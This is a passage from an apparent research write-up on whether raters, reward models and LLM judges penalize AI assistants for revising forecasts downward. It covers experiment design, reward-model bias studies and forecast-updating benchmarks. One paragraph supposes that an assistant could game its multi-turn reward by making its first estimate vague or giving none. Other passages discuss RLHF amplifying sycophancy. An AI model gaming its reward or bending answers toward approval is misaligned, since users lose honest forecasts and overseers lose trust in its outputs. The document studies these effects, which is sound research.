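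About 70% of the votes are the first in their session, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 18% of such conversations on its new interface had several turns. That leaves roughly 17,000 suitable comparisons. Nobody appears to have counted how many contain a restated estimate. If one in 200 does, which is only a guess, and half of those estimates went down, Arena would provide about 42 downward revisions and Search Arena about seven.

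With 50 cases, even a simple test would reliably detect a penalty only if raters chose the revised reply less than about 30% of the time. The regression would need more cases because of its controls. Older Arena releases might double the number of cases, but that would still be too few to detect a mild dislike. A developer would need about 312,000 multi-turn comparisons with separate histories to collect 780 downward revisions at the same rate. A large developer might have that many in its own records. It should first hand-check a few thousand conversations to replace the guessed rate with a measured one.

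The audit should fit each dataset separately, because raters in different datasets have different preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters chose the more agreeable reply more often, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, raters chose the less agreeable reply more often, by 2 points. Where a dataset identifies its raters, as Community Alignment does, the audit can also let β vary by rater.

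A negative coefficient would still leave doubt about the cause, because assistants don't revise at random. An assistant may lower its confidence because its first answer was careless, and the voter may be reacting to that answer rather than to the revision.

### An experiment that changes only the path

Researchers can have the assistant end every conversation at 40% confidence and vary whether it started at 70%, started at 20% or stayed at 40% throughout. They can also vary the reason for the change (new evidence, an unsupported objection or none) and what raters learn about the outcome.

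The same news item won't work for all three paths. A postponed hearing justifies going from 70% to 40%, but an assistant that was already at 40% should then go down to 16%, and one at 20% has no reason to go up. A better design uses two facts and changes their order. Suppose the odds of approval start at 7:8, or about 47%. A state grant for the bridge multiplies them by 8/3, and a postponed hearing multiplies them by 2/7. If the two facts are otherwise unrelated, then

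$$\frac{7}{8}\times\frac{8}{3}\times\frac{2}{7}=\frac{2}{3}$$

in either order, which is 40%. The three conversations with new evidence would be as follows.

| Path | User's first message mentions | User's second message mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 40% | The grant | The postponed hearing |
| 20% to 40% | The postponed hearing | The grant |
| 40% throughout | Both | Both again, in another article |

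Every assistant here has made the right estimate at each step, and all of them have the same information by the end. Their final replies can therefore be identical, for example "I put the chance at 40%. The grant helps, but a postponed hearing often comes before a failed vote." Any preference between these conversations must come from the steps that led to the final estimate.

In the versions with a bare objection or no reason, the user mentions both facts at the start. An assistant that says 70% and then drops to 40% has misjudged those facts and changed its answer without learning anything new, so raters have good reason to mark it down. These versions test whether raters can tell a justified revision from an unjustified one.

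The council should be fictional, so that researchers can assign the outcome at random and raters can't look it up. A third of the raters would see no outcome, a third would read that the council approved the bridge, and a third that it didn't. As in Aiyer and colleagues' replication, each rater should see only one of these conditions.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| 70% to 40% against 40% throughout, with new evidence and no outcome | The penalty for a downward revision |
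| The same for 20% to 40% | The penalty for an upward revision, which shows whether raters dislike change in general |
| New evidence against bare objection | Whether raters distinguish updating from giving way |
| Outcome shown against outcome hidden | What knowing the result adds |
| Event occurred against event did not occur | Whether contradicted revisions lose more than vindicated ones |

Raters should be told to judge only the final reply, because someone who also scores the first estimate could reasonably rate an assistant that revised differently from one that didn't. If the council rejects the bridge, an assistant that said 70% and then 40% has a worse average Brier score than one that said 40% twice (0.325 against 0.16). If the council approves it, the assistant that revised has the better average (0.225 against 0.36). A penalty for revising is therefore hard to defend after approval,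 whether raters score both estimates or only the final one.

### When it is fair to prefer the assistant that held

Assistants in real conversations have to choose whether to keep or revise an estimate, so the experiment should also include an assistant that hears about the postponement after the grant and stays at 70%. If the council then approves the bridge, a rater who prefers this assistant isn't necessarily biased, since 70% also gets the better Brier score. Raters are biased if they penalize a downward revision more than the Brier score warrants when the outcome contradicts it, and reward it less than the score warrants when the outcome supports it.

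Measuring this takes ratings instead of votes, because the size of the difference matters. Let *D*<sub>1</sub> be the average rating for revising minus the average rating for holding when the event occurs, and *D*<sub>0</sub> the same difference when it doesn't. Revising from 70% to 40% worsens the Brier score by 0.27 in the first case and improves it by 0.33 in the second. Suppose raters convert Brier points into rating points at some rate *k*, and also deduct *b* for revising. Then

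$$D_1=-0.27k-b,\qquad D_0=0.33k-b$$

and solving for *b* gives

$$b=-(0.55\,D_1+0.45\,D_0)$$

For example, suppose revising lowers the assistant's rating by 1 point when the council approves the bridge and raises it by 0.6 points when the council doesn't. Then *b* is 0.28. Under the scoring rule, the rating should have fallen by 0.72 points in the first case and risen by 0.88 in the second, so raters scored the revision 0.28 points too low in both.

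If the true probability were 55%, halfway between the two estimates, holding and revising would have the same expected score. With these weights, *b* is therefore the average loss from revising when it neither helps nor hurts accuracy. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives almost the same weights.

The two assistants end on different estimates, so a positive *b* could also reflect raters' dislike of the number 40% or of bad news. The comparison with an assistant that said 40% throughout avoids this problem and is the better measure of a revision penalty. The benchmark shows whether raters' overall treatment of revisions would teach an assistant to keep its estimate too often.

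### How many comparisons the experiment needs

Suppose raters choose the assistant that lowered its estimate 45% of the time, when no preference would give 50%. The usual formula for the number of comparisons needed is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.45\times0.55}\right)^2}{(0.50-0.45)^2}\approx 780$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the preference, if it exists, at 80%. The resulting sample size covers one path, one reason and one outcome condition. Testing one path against the unchanged estimate under all three reasons and all three outcome conditions takes nine such samples, or about 7,000 comparisons. Testing both paths takes about 14,000.

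Detecting smaller effects takes many more comparisons. Distinguishing a choice rate of 47% from 50% would take about 2,200 comparisons per cell. The rate for hedged texts in Zhou and colleagues' data is about 47%. Testing whether two cells differ, say 45% after approval and 50% after rejection, takes about 1,560 comparisons in each.

The 780 comparisons must also be independent, which they aren't if the same raters make many of them. If each rater makes *m* comparisons and the correlation between any two of a rater's choices is ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so a cell needs about 1,500 comparisons from 150 raters.

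The conversations should vary too, because 780 votes on one conversation about a bridge show only how people judge that conversation. In a related result, *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that an automated judge learned more from 50,000 comparisons with one label each than from 5,000 with ten labels each. But the two sets were used with different training methods, and the labels came from an AI model playing different people.

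Some votes will be unusable. In the first stage of *RSI Arena* (2026), a project that had visitors compare models, 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed checks such as whether the voter had enough time to read both answers. Voters picked a winner in only 1,003 of those. At that rate, researchers would need about 1,300 votes to get 780 usable choices.

### What can go wrong

Raters may guess the purpose of the test if two conversations end with the same words and differ only in an earlier confidence level. Most comparisons should therefore be fillers on other subjects. Researchers can also vary the wording of the final replies slightly, as long as they use each wording equally often with each earlier confidence level. Raters should be able to choose a tie, so that they don't have to invent a reason to prefer one conversation. A second version of the test, in which each person rates only one conversation,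 would hide the purpose better but would need more people.

Other raters will not notice the confidence estimates. Asking them to recall both estimates shows who noticed the change, but this question should come after the rating so that it doesn't draw attention to the revision beforehand. The main analysis should include people who missed the change, since raters miss things in ordinary work too. Some raters may also need practice with probabilities. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants first practised on examples such as drawing balls from a bag with known contents.

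The assistant's tone is likely to vary with the path its estimate took unless researchers prevent it. An assistant that has lowered its estimate would naturally write "I'm now less confident", while one that hasn't might write "I still think". The main test should therefore use a final reply that mentions no earlier estimate. In a separate version, the assistant can admit the change, to test whether openness helps as it seemed to with Sen and Lee's chatbot. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the opening of a reply can have an outsized influence on raters, so the estimate should also appear in the same place in every reply.

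The choice of raters also matters, because paid raters lack the stake in the outcome that a user may have. When Miroyan and colleagues had experts judge 100 of their users' comparisons, the experts agreed with the users on only 68% of the comparisons without ties. A developer that trains on users' feedback should therefore repeat the experiment with people who have something at stake, such as a bonus if the council approves the bridge.

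A low rating also doesn't prove that people would stop using the assistant. *In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024), a study of election forecasts, found that people's stated trust in a display differed from how they acted on it. The rater experiment could end by letting participants bet a small sum with or against the assistant's next estimate.

### Results that would count for or against a penalty

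Researchers should specify the main comparison before collecting data, because nine separate tests would give at least one false positive about 37% of the time. The main comparison should be the downward revision after new evidence, with the outcome hidden. If raters choose the revising assistant significantly less than half the time in that comparison, they penalize downward revisions. If they penalize the increase from 20% to 40% just as much, they dislike change in either direction.

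If the penalty instead appears only after raters learn that the council approved the bridge, it would matter mainly for feedback that users leave once they know the outcome. If the assistant that moved up from 20% also gets higher ratings after approval, and the one that moved down gets higher ratings after rejection, raters are probably extending the trend, as Hohle and Teigen's participants did. If the penalty appears only when the assistant lowered its confidence after an objection that offered no evidence, that would count against the idea that raters punish honest revision.

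An even split would be good evidence against a large penalty. With 780 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a result of 50% would make a true choice rate below 46.5% unlikely but wouldn't rule out 48%. Detecting a preference that small would take about 4,900 comparisons.

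## How to test reward models and automated judges

A reward model can have a larger or smaller revision penalty than the raters whose choices trained it. It is also much easier to test, because it can score thousands of conversations in minutes and its scores aren't affected by fatigue or guesses about the experiment's purpose. The closest published evidence comes from tests of stated confidence and hedging in single answers.

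### High confidence attached to the same answer

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the older baseline experiments. The team took chosen and rejected replies from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and added a random confidence score to each. Scores from 7 to 10 counted as high and scores from 0 to 3 as low. When two copies of the same reply differed only in this score, the reward models favored the high-confidence copy, whether the reply was chosen or rejected. When the rejected reply had a high score and the chosen reply a low one, the models picked the rejected reply much more often than without the scores.

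Leng and colleagues tried two fixes. One trains the reward model further on copies of the same reply, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones. If *c* is the chosen reply, *r* the rejected one, and *h* and *l* are high and low confidence, the training minimizes the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(c,h)-R(c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(r,l)-R(r,h)\big)$$

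where *R* is the score and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability.

The other fix leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the assistant trains. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare reply, and compares that score *R* with a running average *A* of recent scores. If *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the assistant receives

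$$R+2(R-A)(s-0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 2. A reply that scores 3 then earns 4 points if the assistant is fully confident and 2 if it has no confidence. A reply that scores 1 earns 0 points with full confidence and 2 with none.

The table below shows results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column is roughly the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

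| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Standard | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Standard, with prompts that ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Adjusted scores | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Both fixes reduced calibration error without hurting accuracy, and scores on general conversation hardly changed. But the model's confidence remained a poor guide to which answers were right, so the improvement probably came mostly from lower confidence on all answers. On math problems that the model had to answer without working through them first, it was right about one time in ten, and its calibration error was still 0.80 after the second fix.

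Neither fix would work unchanged on forecasts, because both assume that a better reply should express more confidence. That is reasonable for exam questions, but the best reply about the bridge gives a 40% probability. Under the second fix, a well-argued reply with an above-average score would score even higher if it claimed near-certainty.

### Doubt added to right and wrong answers

*One Bias After Another* repeats this kind of test on five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. It adds "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to right and wrong answers. If *C* is a correct answer, *I* an incorrect one and *U* the expression of uncertainty, a reward model that knows the subject should score them in this order:

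$$r(C)\ \geq\ r(C+U)\ \geq\ r(I+U)\ \geq\ r(I)$$

All five models generally made the mistake of preferring a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Across four sets of questions, this held for all but one of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The models also chose the correct answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points, when it expressed doubt and the incorrect one didn't.

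The proposed correction works on the reward model's internal numbers. Before it outputs a score, a reward model represents the conversation as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers average these lists over hedged answers, subtract the average over plain answers, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *p* that stands for hedging. They then remove that direction from every new conversation before the model computes its score:

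$$h' = h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

This needs a few hundred example pairs per question set and no retraining. The ranges in the table cover the four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer, before | Prefers hedged wrong answer, after | Points of accuracy lost to hedging, before | Points of accuracy lost to hedging, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 27–39% | 44–49% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
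| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 50–83% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 60–70% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 57–80% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 47–76% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

After the correction, how often Skywork-Llama-8B favored blunt answers depended on whether it ranked the question correctly, so the correction did more than add a bonus for hedging. Before it, the model scored the blunt version of the right answer higher 99.7% of the time on exam questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of the time on those it ranked incorrectly. Afterwards, these figures were 65% and 34%. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

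The same method worked less reliably on explicit confidence labels. The correlation between correctness and the model's preferred confidence label rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, though a half-strength correction left the Llama model's correlation unchanged. The method did not work for sycophancy, since reducing agreement with users who were wrong tended to reduce agreement with users who were right.

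A developer could look for a "lowered its estimate" direction in the same way, using conversations that differ only in the assistant's earlier number. The trouble with sycophancy suggests that removing this direction might also remove whatever the reward model uses to distinguish an assistant that learned something from one that gave in.

### Judges built from language models

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether hedging affects language models used in place of human raters. In one test, the judge sees a question and a reference answer, then decides whether a candidate answer is correct. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain wording but 73.7% of the same answers with a hedge. For Llama 3 8B, acceptance fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo did not penalize hedging in these answers.

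Hedging can reverse an automated judge's ranking of two models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, replies from a stronger GPT model beat those from a weaker one 58.6% of the time. With hedges added to its replies, the stronger model won only 22.8% of the time. Changing the judges' prompts only partly reduced this effect.

People did much better on the same task. Nine annotators, three for each version, marked 100 answers and were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. They checked facts against a reference rather than choosing the reply they preferred, so this doesn't contradict the weak dislike of hedging in human preference data. But it means AI-generated preference data may contain a penalty for hedging that came from the judge, not from people.

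EMBER's judges are now old, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) tested newer ones for nine other biases. Language-model judges from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. Typed decision models, which output a probability for each option instead of text and cost far less, were more biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Such a judge might mark down "I'm sorry, I was too optimistic" for its regretful tone alone. The tests didn't cover hedging or revision, so the size of either penalty in current judges is unknown.

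Information about earlier drafts can also influence a judge. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. The prompt either contained only the text and the task, called the text a revision, or called it a revision and added an attempt number and a random low score from an earlier round. Seven of the eight judges gave lower ratings when shown the low score. The average fell by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and the share of texts above the pass mark by 14 percentage points; for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the drops were 0.71 points and 22 percentage points. Calling the text a revision without giving a score generally had a smaller effect. In a follow-up test, neither a warning to disregard the extra information nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect.

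That study used revised drafts and grades rather than revised forecasts and probabilities. Still, a judge that grades a conversation turn by turn may see its own earlier grades, and a low grade for the first estimate could lower the grade for the second. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded but Not Immune* that even when judges could run code and inspect files, a false note from an earlier reviewer overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts.

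### A paired probe for revisions

Researchers can also test reward models on the conversations proposed for the rater experiment. In the main pair, the assistant goes from 70% to 40% in one conversation and says 40% throughout in the other. Both end with the same reply, which states the estimate and then gives the reasons.

Comparing the two scores directly can mislead, because preference data determine only the differences between scores for replies to the same conversation. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*, adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change how well the scores fit the data, so one conversation may get higher scores than another for reasons that have no effect on training.

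The probe therefore needs a baseline reply within each conversation. A simple choice is the same reply without its first sentence, which gives the reasons but no estimate. The penalty is then the difference between what the estimate adds in the steady conversation and what it adds in the one where the assistant had said 70%:

$$\text{penalty}=\big[r(x_{40},y)-r(x_{40},y_0)\big]-\big[r(x_{70},y)-r(x_{70},y_0)\big]$$

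Here *x* is the conversation, with the assistant's first estimate as its subscript, *y* is the full reply and *y*<sub>0</sub> is the baseline. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| First estimate | Full reply | Reasons only | Value of stating 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The full replies differ by 0.8, but the revision penalty is only 0.2. An unbiased reward model would give a penalty of about zero. The baseline is imperfect because a reply with no number leaves the outdated 70% uncorrected in one of the conversations. A good reward model might score that reply lower, which would hide part of the penalty. Repeating the calculation with other baselines, such as a reply that declines to give an estimate, would show how much the result depends on the baseline.

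The probe should also check whether the reward model distinguishes justified revisions from unjustified ones. Here every version begins with the grant and the assistant's 70% estimate, and only the user's next message varies.

| User's next message | Expected order of replies |
|---|---|
| The committee has postponed its hearing | 40% above 70%, and 40% above 15% |
| "I don't think so. Are you sure?" | 70% above 40% |

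These replies belong to the same conversation, so their scores can be compared directly. A reward model that ranks the 70% reply first in both cases favors keeping confidence at 70% whatever the user says, and one that ranks the 40% reply first in both favors lowering it to 40%. A model can pass both tests and still penalize revision if the penalty is too small to change the ranking.

One conversation is weak evidence, so the developer should write several hundred on different subjects. If the penalty varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 1 point, the developer could use 400 of them to estimate the average penalty to within about 0.1 points. The set should include upward revisions, as in the rater experiment. It should also include final replies without hedging words, so that the developer doesn't mistake a dislike of phrases like "I'm not sure" for a penalty on lowering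 confidence.

The developer should also compare the penalty with the reward model's usual range of scores. In the tests for *One Bias After Another*, the average gap between good and bad replies was 10.7 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.8 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. A penalty of 0.2 would be about 2% of the gap for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 7% for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

An automated judge can compare the same conversations in pairs. Each pair should appear in both orders, and the prompt shouldn't include earlier grades or call the reply a revision. The judge should also see some prompts twice, because judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical prompts. To correct for this, Lukassen and colleagues subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change with the cue. The events should be fictional or too recent to be in the judge's training data. If that data included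 the result of the council's vote, the judge could show outcome bias even though the prompt never mentions the result.

### How training magnifies a small penalty

A penalty of 0.2 sounds negligible, but training can turn it into a large change in behavior. Developers commonly train the assistant to earn high scores while charging it for moving away from its original behavior:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

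Here π is the trained assistant, π<sub>ref</sub> is the assistant before training, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart their replies are. A small β makes it cheap to move away. The best solution has a known form, in which the probability of each reply is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the assistant either revises or holds. Dividing the expression for revising by the one for holding gives

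$$\frac{\pi(\text{revise})}{\pi(\text{hold})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{revise})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{hold})}\times e^{(r_{\text{revise}}-r_{\text{hold}})/\beta}$$

So training multiplies the odds of revising by *e* raised to the power of the score difference divided by β. If the assistant revised half the time before training, its odds of revising were 1. A penalty of 0.2 with a β of 0.1 reduces those odds to *e*<sup>−2</sup>, or about 0.135, so the assistant now revises about 12% of the time.

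If raters choose the revising reply 45% of the time, a reward model learns a penalty of 0.2 for revising under the Bradley-Terry formula. The table gives the share of replies that revise after training, starting from 50%, for this and other levels of dislike.

| Raters choose the revision | Score penalty | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0.12 | 44% | 23% | 8% |
| 45% | 0.20 | 40% | 12% | 2% |
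| 40% | 0.41 | 31% | 2% | 0.03% |

These figures describe the theoretical optimum when the penalty is the only difference between the replies' rewards. In practice, the reward model should also give credit for using the new evidence. If that credit is 0.3, training with an unbiased reward model at a β of 0.1 would raise the share of revisions from 50% to 95%. With the penalty, it would rise only to 73%. The assistant would still revise more than before training, so a developer who only compared its behavior before and after would miss the penalty.

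*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes the same mechanism for sycophancy and shows that the shift also depends on how undecided the assistant was before training. With a penalty of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, an assistant that revised 99% of the time before training would still revise 93% of the time afterward. When scores vary within each group of replies, the averages alone don't determine the direction of the shift, because a few very high-scoring replies can outweigh the rest.

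Some developers generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score. Only the ranking affects which reply is kept, so a tiny penalty for lowering confidence can matter as much as a large one. Suppose half of all candidate replies lower the model's confidence and the scores differ only by the penalty. With four candidates, the chosen reply lowers confidence only if all four do, which happens one time in 16.

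The assistant may also learn to avoid having to revise. In older setups, it writes only the last reply, and the earlier estimate comes from a dataset. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes multi-turn training in which the assistant writes every reply and its reward is the average score. If revising lowers the score, an assistant trained this way could protect its reward by making its first estimate vague or by giving none. The paired probe wouldn't catch this because it fixes the first estimate in advance.

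### When the ratings reflect the outcome

The calculation so far assumes a fixed dislike of revision. Raters who know what happened may instead treat contradicted and vindicated revisions differently. Take the revision from 70% to 40% when the true probability is 40%, and suppose a rater feels the loss in Brier score twice as strongly as the score warrants and the gain half as strongly. In the table, negative numbers are losses:

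| | Council approves (40%) | Council does not approve (60%) | Expected value of revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.27 | +0.33 | +0.09 |
| Biased rater | −0.54 | +0.165 | −0.12 |

The correct revision now has a negative expected value. Either distortion alone would make it slightly negative. For this rater, lowering confidence to 40% has a positive expected value only if the true probability is below about 23%, compared with 55% under the Brier score.

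The multipliers are assumptions, but they aren't extreme. Together they overweight losses relative to gains by a factor of four. In Burgeno and Joslyn's snowfall experiments, a wrong revision lost roughly three to eight times as much trust as a correct one gained.

A reward model doesn't have the outcome as an input when it scores a new reply, so if a developer fits it to such ratings, it will learn their average. If one Brier point counts as one point of reward, β is 0.1, and the assistant revised half the time before training, accurate ratings would raise the share of revisions to 71%, while the biased ratings would lower it to 24%.

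Developers sometimes deliberately make the reward for revising depend on the outcome. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a training reward that is highest when a revision corrects a wrong answer and lowest when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. This makes sense for questions with a settled answer, but on yes-or-no forecasts it would penalize a revision like the bridge assistant's whenever the event later occurred.

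### Checking a fix on the trained assistant

A correction can pass every test of the reward model and still fail in training. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long replies. The average reply fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty did not raise confidence or lower accuracy. A model trained to be brief may drop hedges because they add words.

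Researchers have proved that no test on a fixed set of replies can distinguish a fix that works from one that moves the problem elsewhere. They surveyed 30 published methods for correcting reward models and related systems, and none reported enough evidence to show that the problem hadn't just moved. They also retested the correction for length from *One Bias After Another* by using the corrected reward models to pick the best of several replies. The picks improved for four of the five reward models.

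After correcting a revision penalty, a developer should briefly train an assistant against the new reward model, or use that model to choose among many replies, and then measure how the assistant behaves. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. For revisions, the most important comparison is between how often the assistant lowers its estimate after real evidence and how often it does so after a bare "Are you sure?" If both rates rise, the fix has taught the assistant to lower its estimate when challenged, whether or not it has been given evidence.

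## How current models revise their estimates

If raters penalize revision and training passes that penalty on to assistants, assistants should revise too little, too late, or less readily downward than upward. Published tests have found that some models revise too little and others too much. Two studies measure upward and downward revisions separately, and they found opposite results. None of these studies compares the same model before and after preference training, so even a clear pattern wouldn't show that raters caused it.

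### Two tests that don't need the outcome

A developer can look for faulty revisions without waiting for the council to vote. The martingale test looks for predictable revisions by regressing each revision on the estimate that came before it:

$$p_1-p_0=\beta_0+\beta_1\,p_0+\varepsilon$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the first estimate, *p*<sub>1</sub> is the revised one and ε is the part of the revision that the first estimate doesn't predict. For a rational forecaster, β<sub>0</sub> and β<sub>1</sub> are both zero. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the slope β<sub>1</sub> to measure how predictable a model's revisions are. A positive slope means that high estimates tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which they call entrenchment. A negative slope means that estimates tend to move back towards the middle, a sign of over-reaction to news.

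The second test comes from Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. For a yes-or-no event, it measures uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Over a series of estimates from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>T</sub>, a rational forecaster satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-p_{t-1})^2\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[p_0(1-p_0)-p_T(1-p_T)\big]$$

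The left side is the total squared movement and the right side is the loss of uncertainty. They match because a rational forecaster changes an estimate only after learning something, and learning reduces uncertainty on average. More movement than loss of uncertainty suggests over-reaction, and less suggests entrenchment.

The table shows the results of both tests for five invented forecasters. Each starts at 70% on half the questions and at 30% on the other half, then gets good or bad news equally often. Good news makes the event more likely. The right revision is always 20 percentage points.

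| Forecaster | From 70%, after good / bad news | From 30%, after good / bad news | Average revision | Slope | Movement minus uncertainty lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revises correctly | 90% / 50% | 50% / 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halves every revision | 80% / 60% | 40% / 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halves downward revisions | 90% / 60% | 50% / 20% | +5 points | 0 | 0 |
| Halves revisions towards 50% | 90% / 60% | 40% / 10% | 0 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
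| Over-reacts | 95% / 35% | 65% / 5% | 0 | −0.25 | +0.02 |

The fourth forecaster resists evidence against the favoured answer. The average revision is +5 points from 70% and −5 points from 30%, so the slope is 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25. Squared movement averages (0.04 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.025. Uncertainty falls from 0.21 to an average of 0.165, a loss of 0.045, which is 0.02 more than the average squared movement.

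This inquiry is about the third forecaster, who passes both tests. A reluctance to lower the probability of events shows up only in the average revision, which should be zero as long as nobody has selected the news for its direction. The second forecaster passes too, as would one who never revised. Halved revisions show up only later, when each revision tends to go in the same direction as the one before. A developer should therefore report upward and downward revisions separately, and regress each revision on the previous one.

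Measurement error can make a rational model look over-reactive. If a reading of the first estimate happens to come out too high, the revision that follows looks too low by the same amount, which tilts the slope downward. With the starting estimates in the table and a random error of 5 points in each reading, a perfect forecaster would get a slope of about −0.06. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, correct for this by bringing in the estimate from one step earlier, whose error is separate:

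$$\tilde{\beta}_1=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_{t+1}-p_t,\;p_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(p_t,\;p_{t-1})}$$

In their simulation of a rational agent, the ordinary slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002. Conversations with only two estimates have no earlier step, but a developer could elicit the first estimate twice, in separate copies of the conversation, and use the repeat in place of the earlier step.

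### Models that reason their way further into a first estimate

He et al. applied the martingale test to six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated the probability expressed at each step.

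The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step on forecasts, 0.086 on papers and 0.103 on opinions. At the forecasting slope, a model starting at 70% would move about 1.5 points further upward per step than one starting at 30%. This is a small difference, but it can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Forecasts were less accurate in the setups with larger slopes. Random scoring errors would push the slope down, so they probably don't explain the positive slopes.

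A positive slope can also occur because a model's first estimates are too cautious. Good reasoning will then move an estimate of 60% up and an estimate of 40% down, and the test will record this as entrenchment. The result also depended on how the models reasoned. When two copies of a model debated opposite sides of a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

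These models were also responding to their own arguments, without any outside evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that even repetition can shift a model's probabilities. When Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, its probabilities drifted for about the first five answers before settling down. A test of how models respond to new evidence therefore needs a control conversation in which the user sends a message that contains none.

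### Revisions after real news

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tests how models revise their forecasts after reading news. Its benchmark, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a news item. A model estimates the event's probability from the question alone, then again with the news. The researchers compare the change with the shift in the crowd forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, so a model that lowers its estimate doesn't lose marks just because the event later happens.

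The table shows how often the model's stated probability moved in the same direction as the crowd's, counting "no change" as a direction. The reasoning versions had extra training in working through problems.

| Model | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 23.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.0% | 35.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 22.0% | 33.6% |

The models did better when asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The two larger reasoning models then matched the crowd 47% and 49% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. This suggests that part of their difficulty was in turning a judgment about direction into a number.

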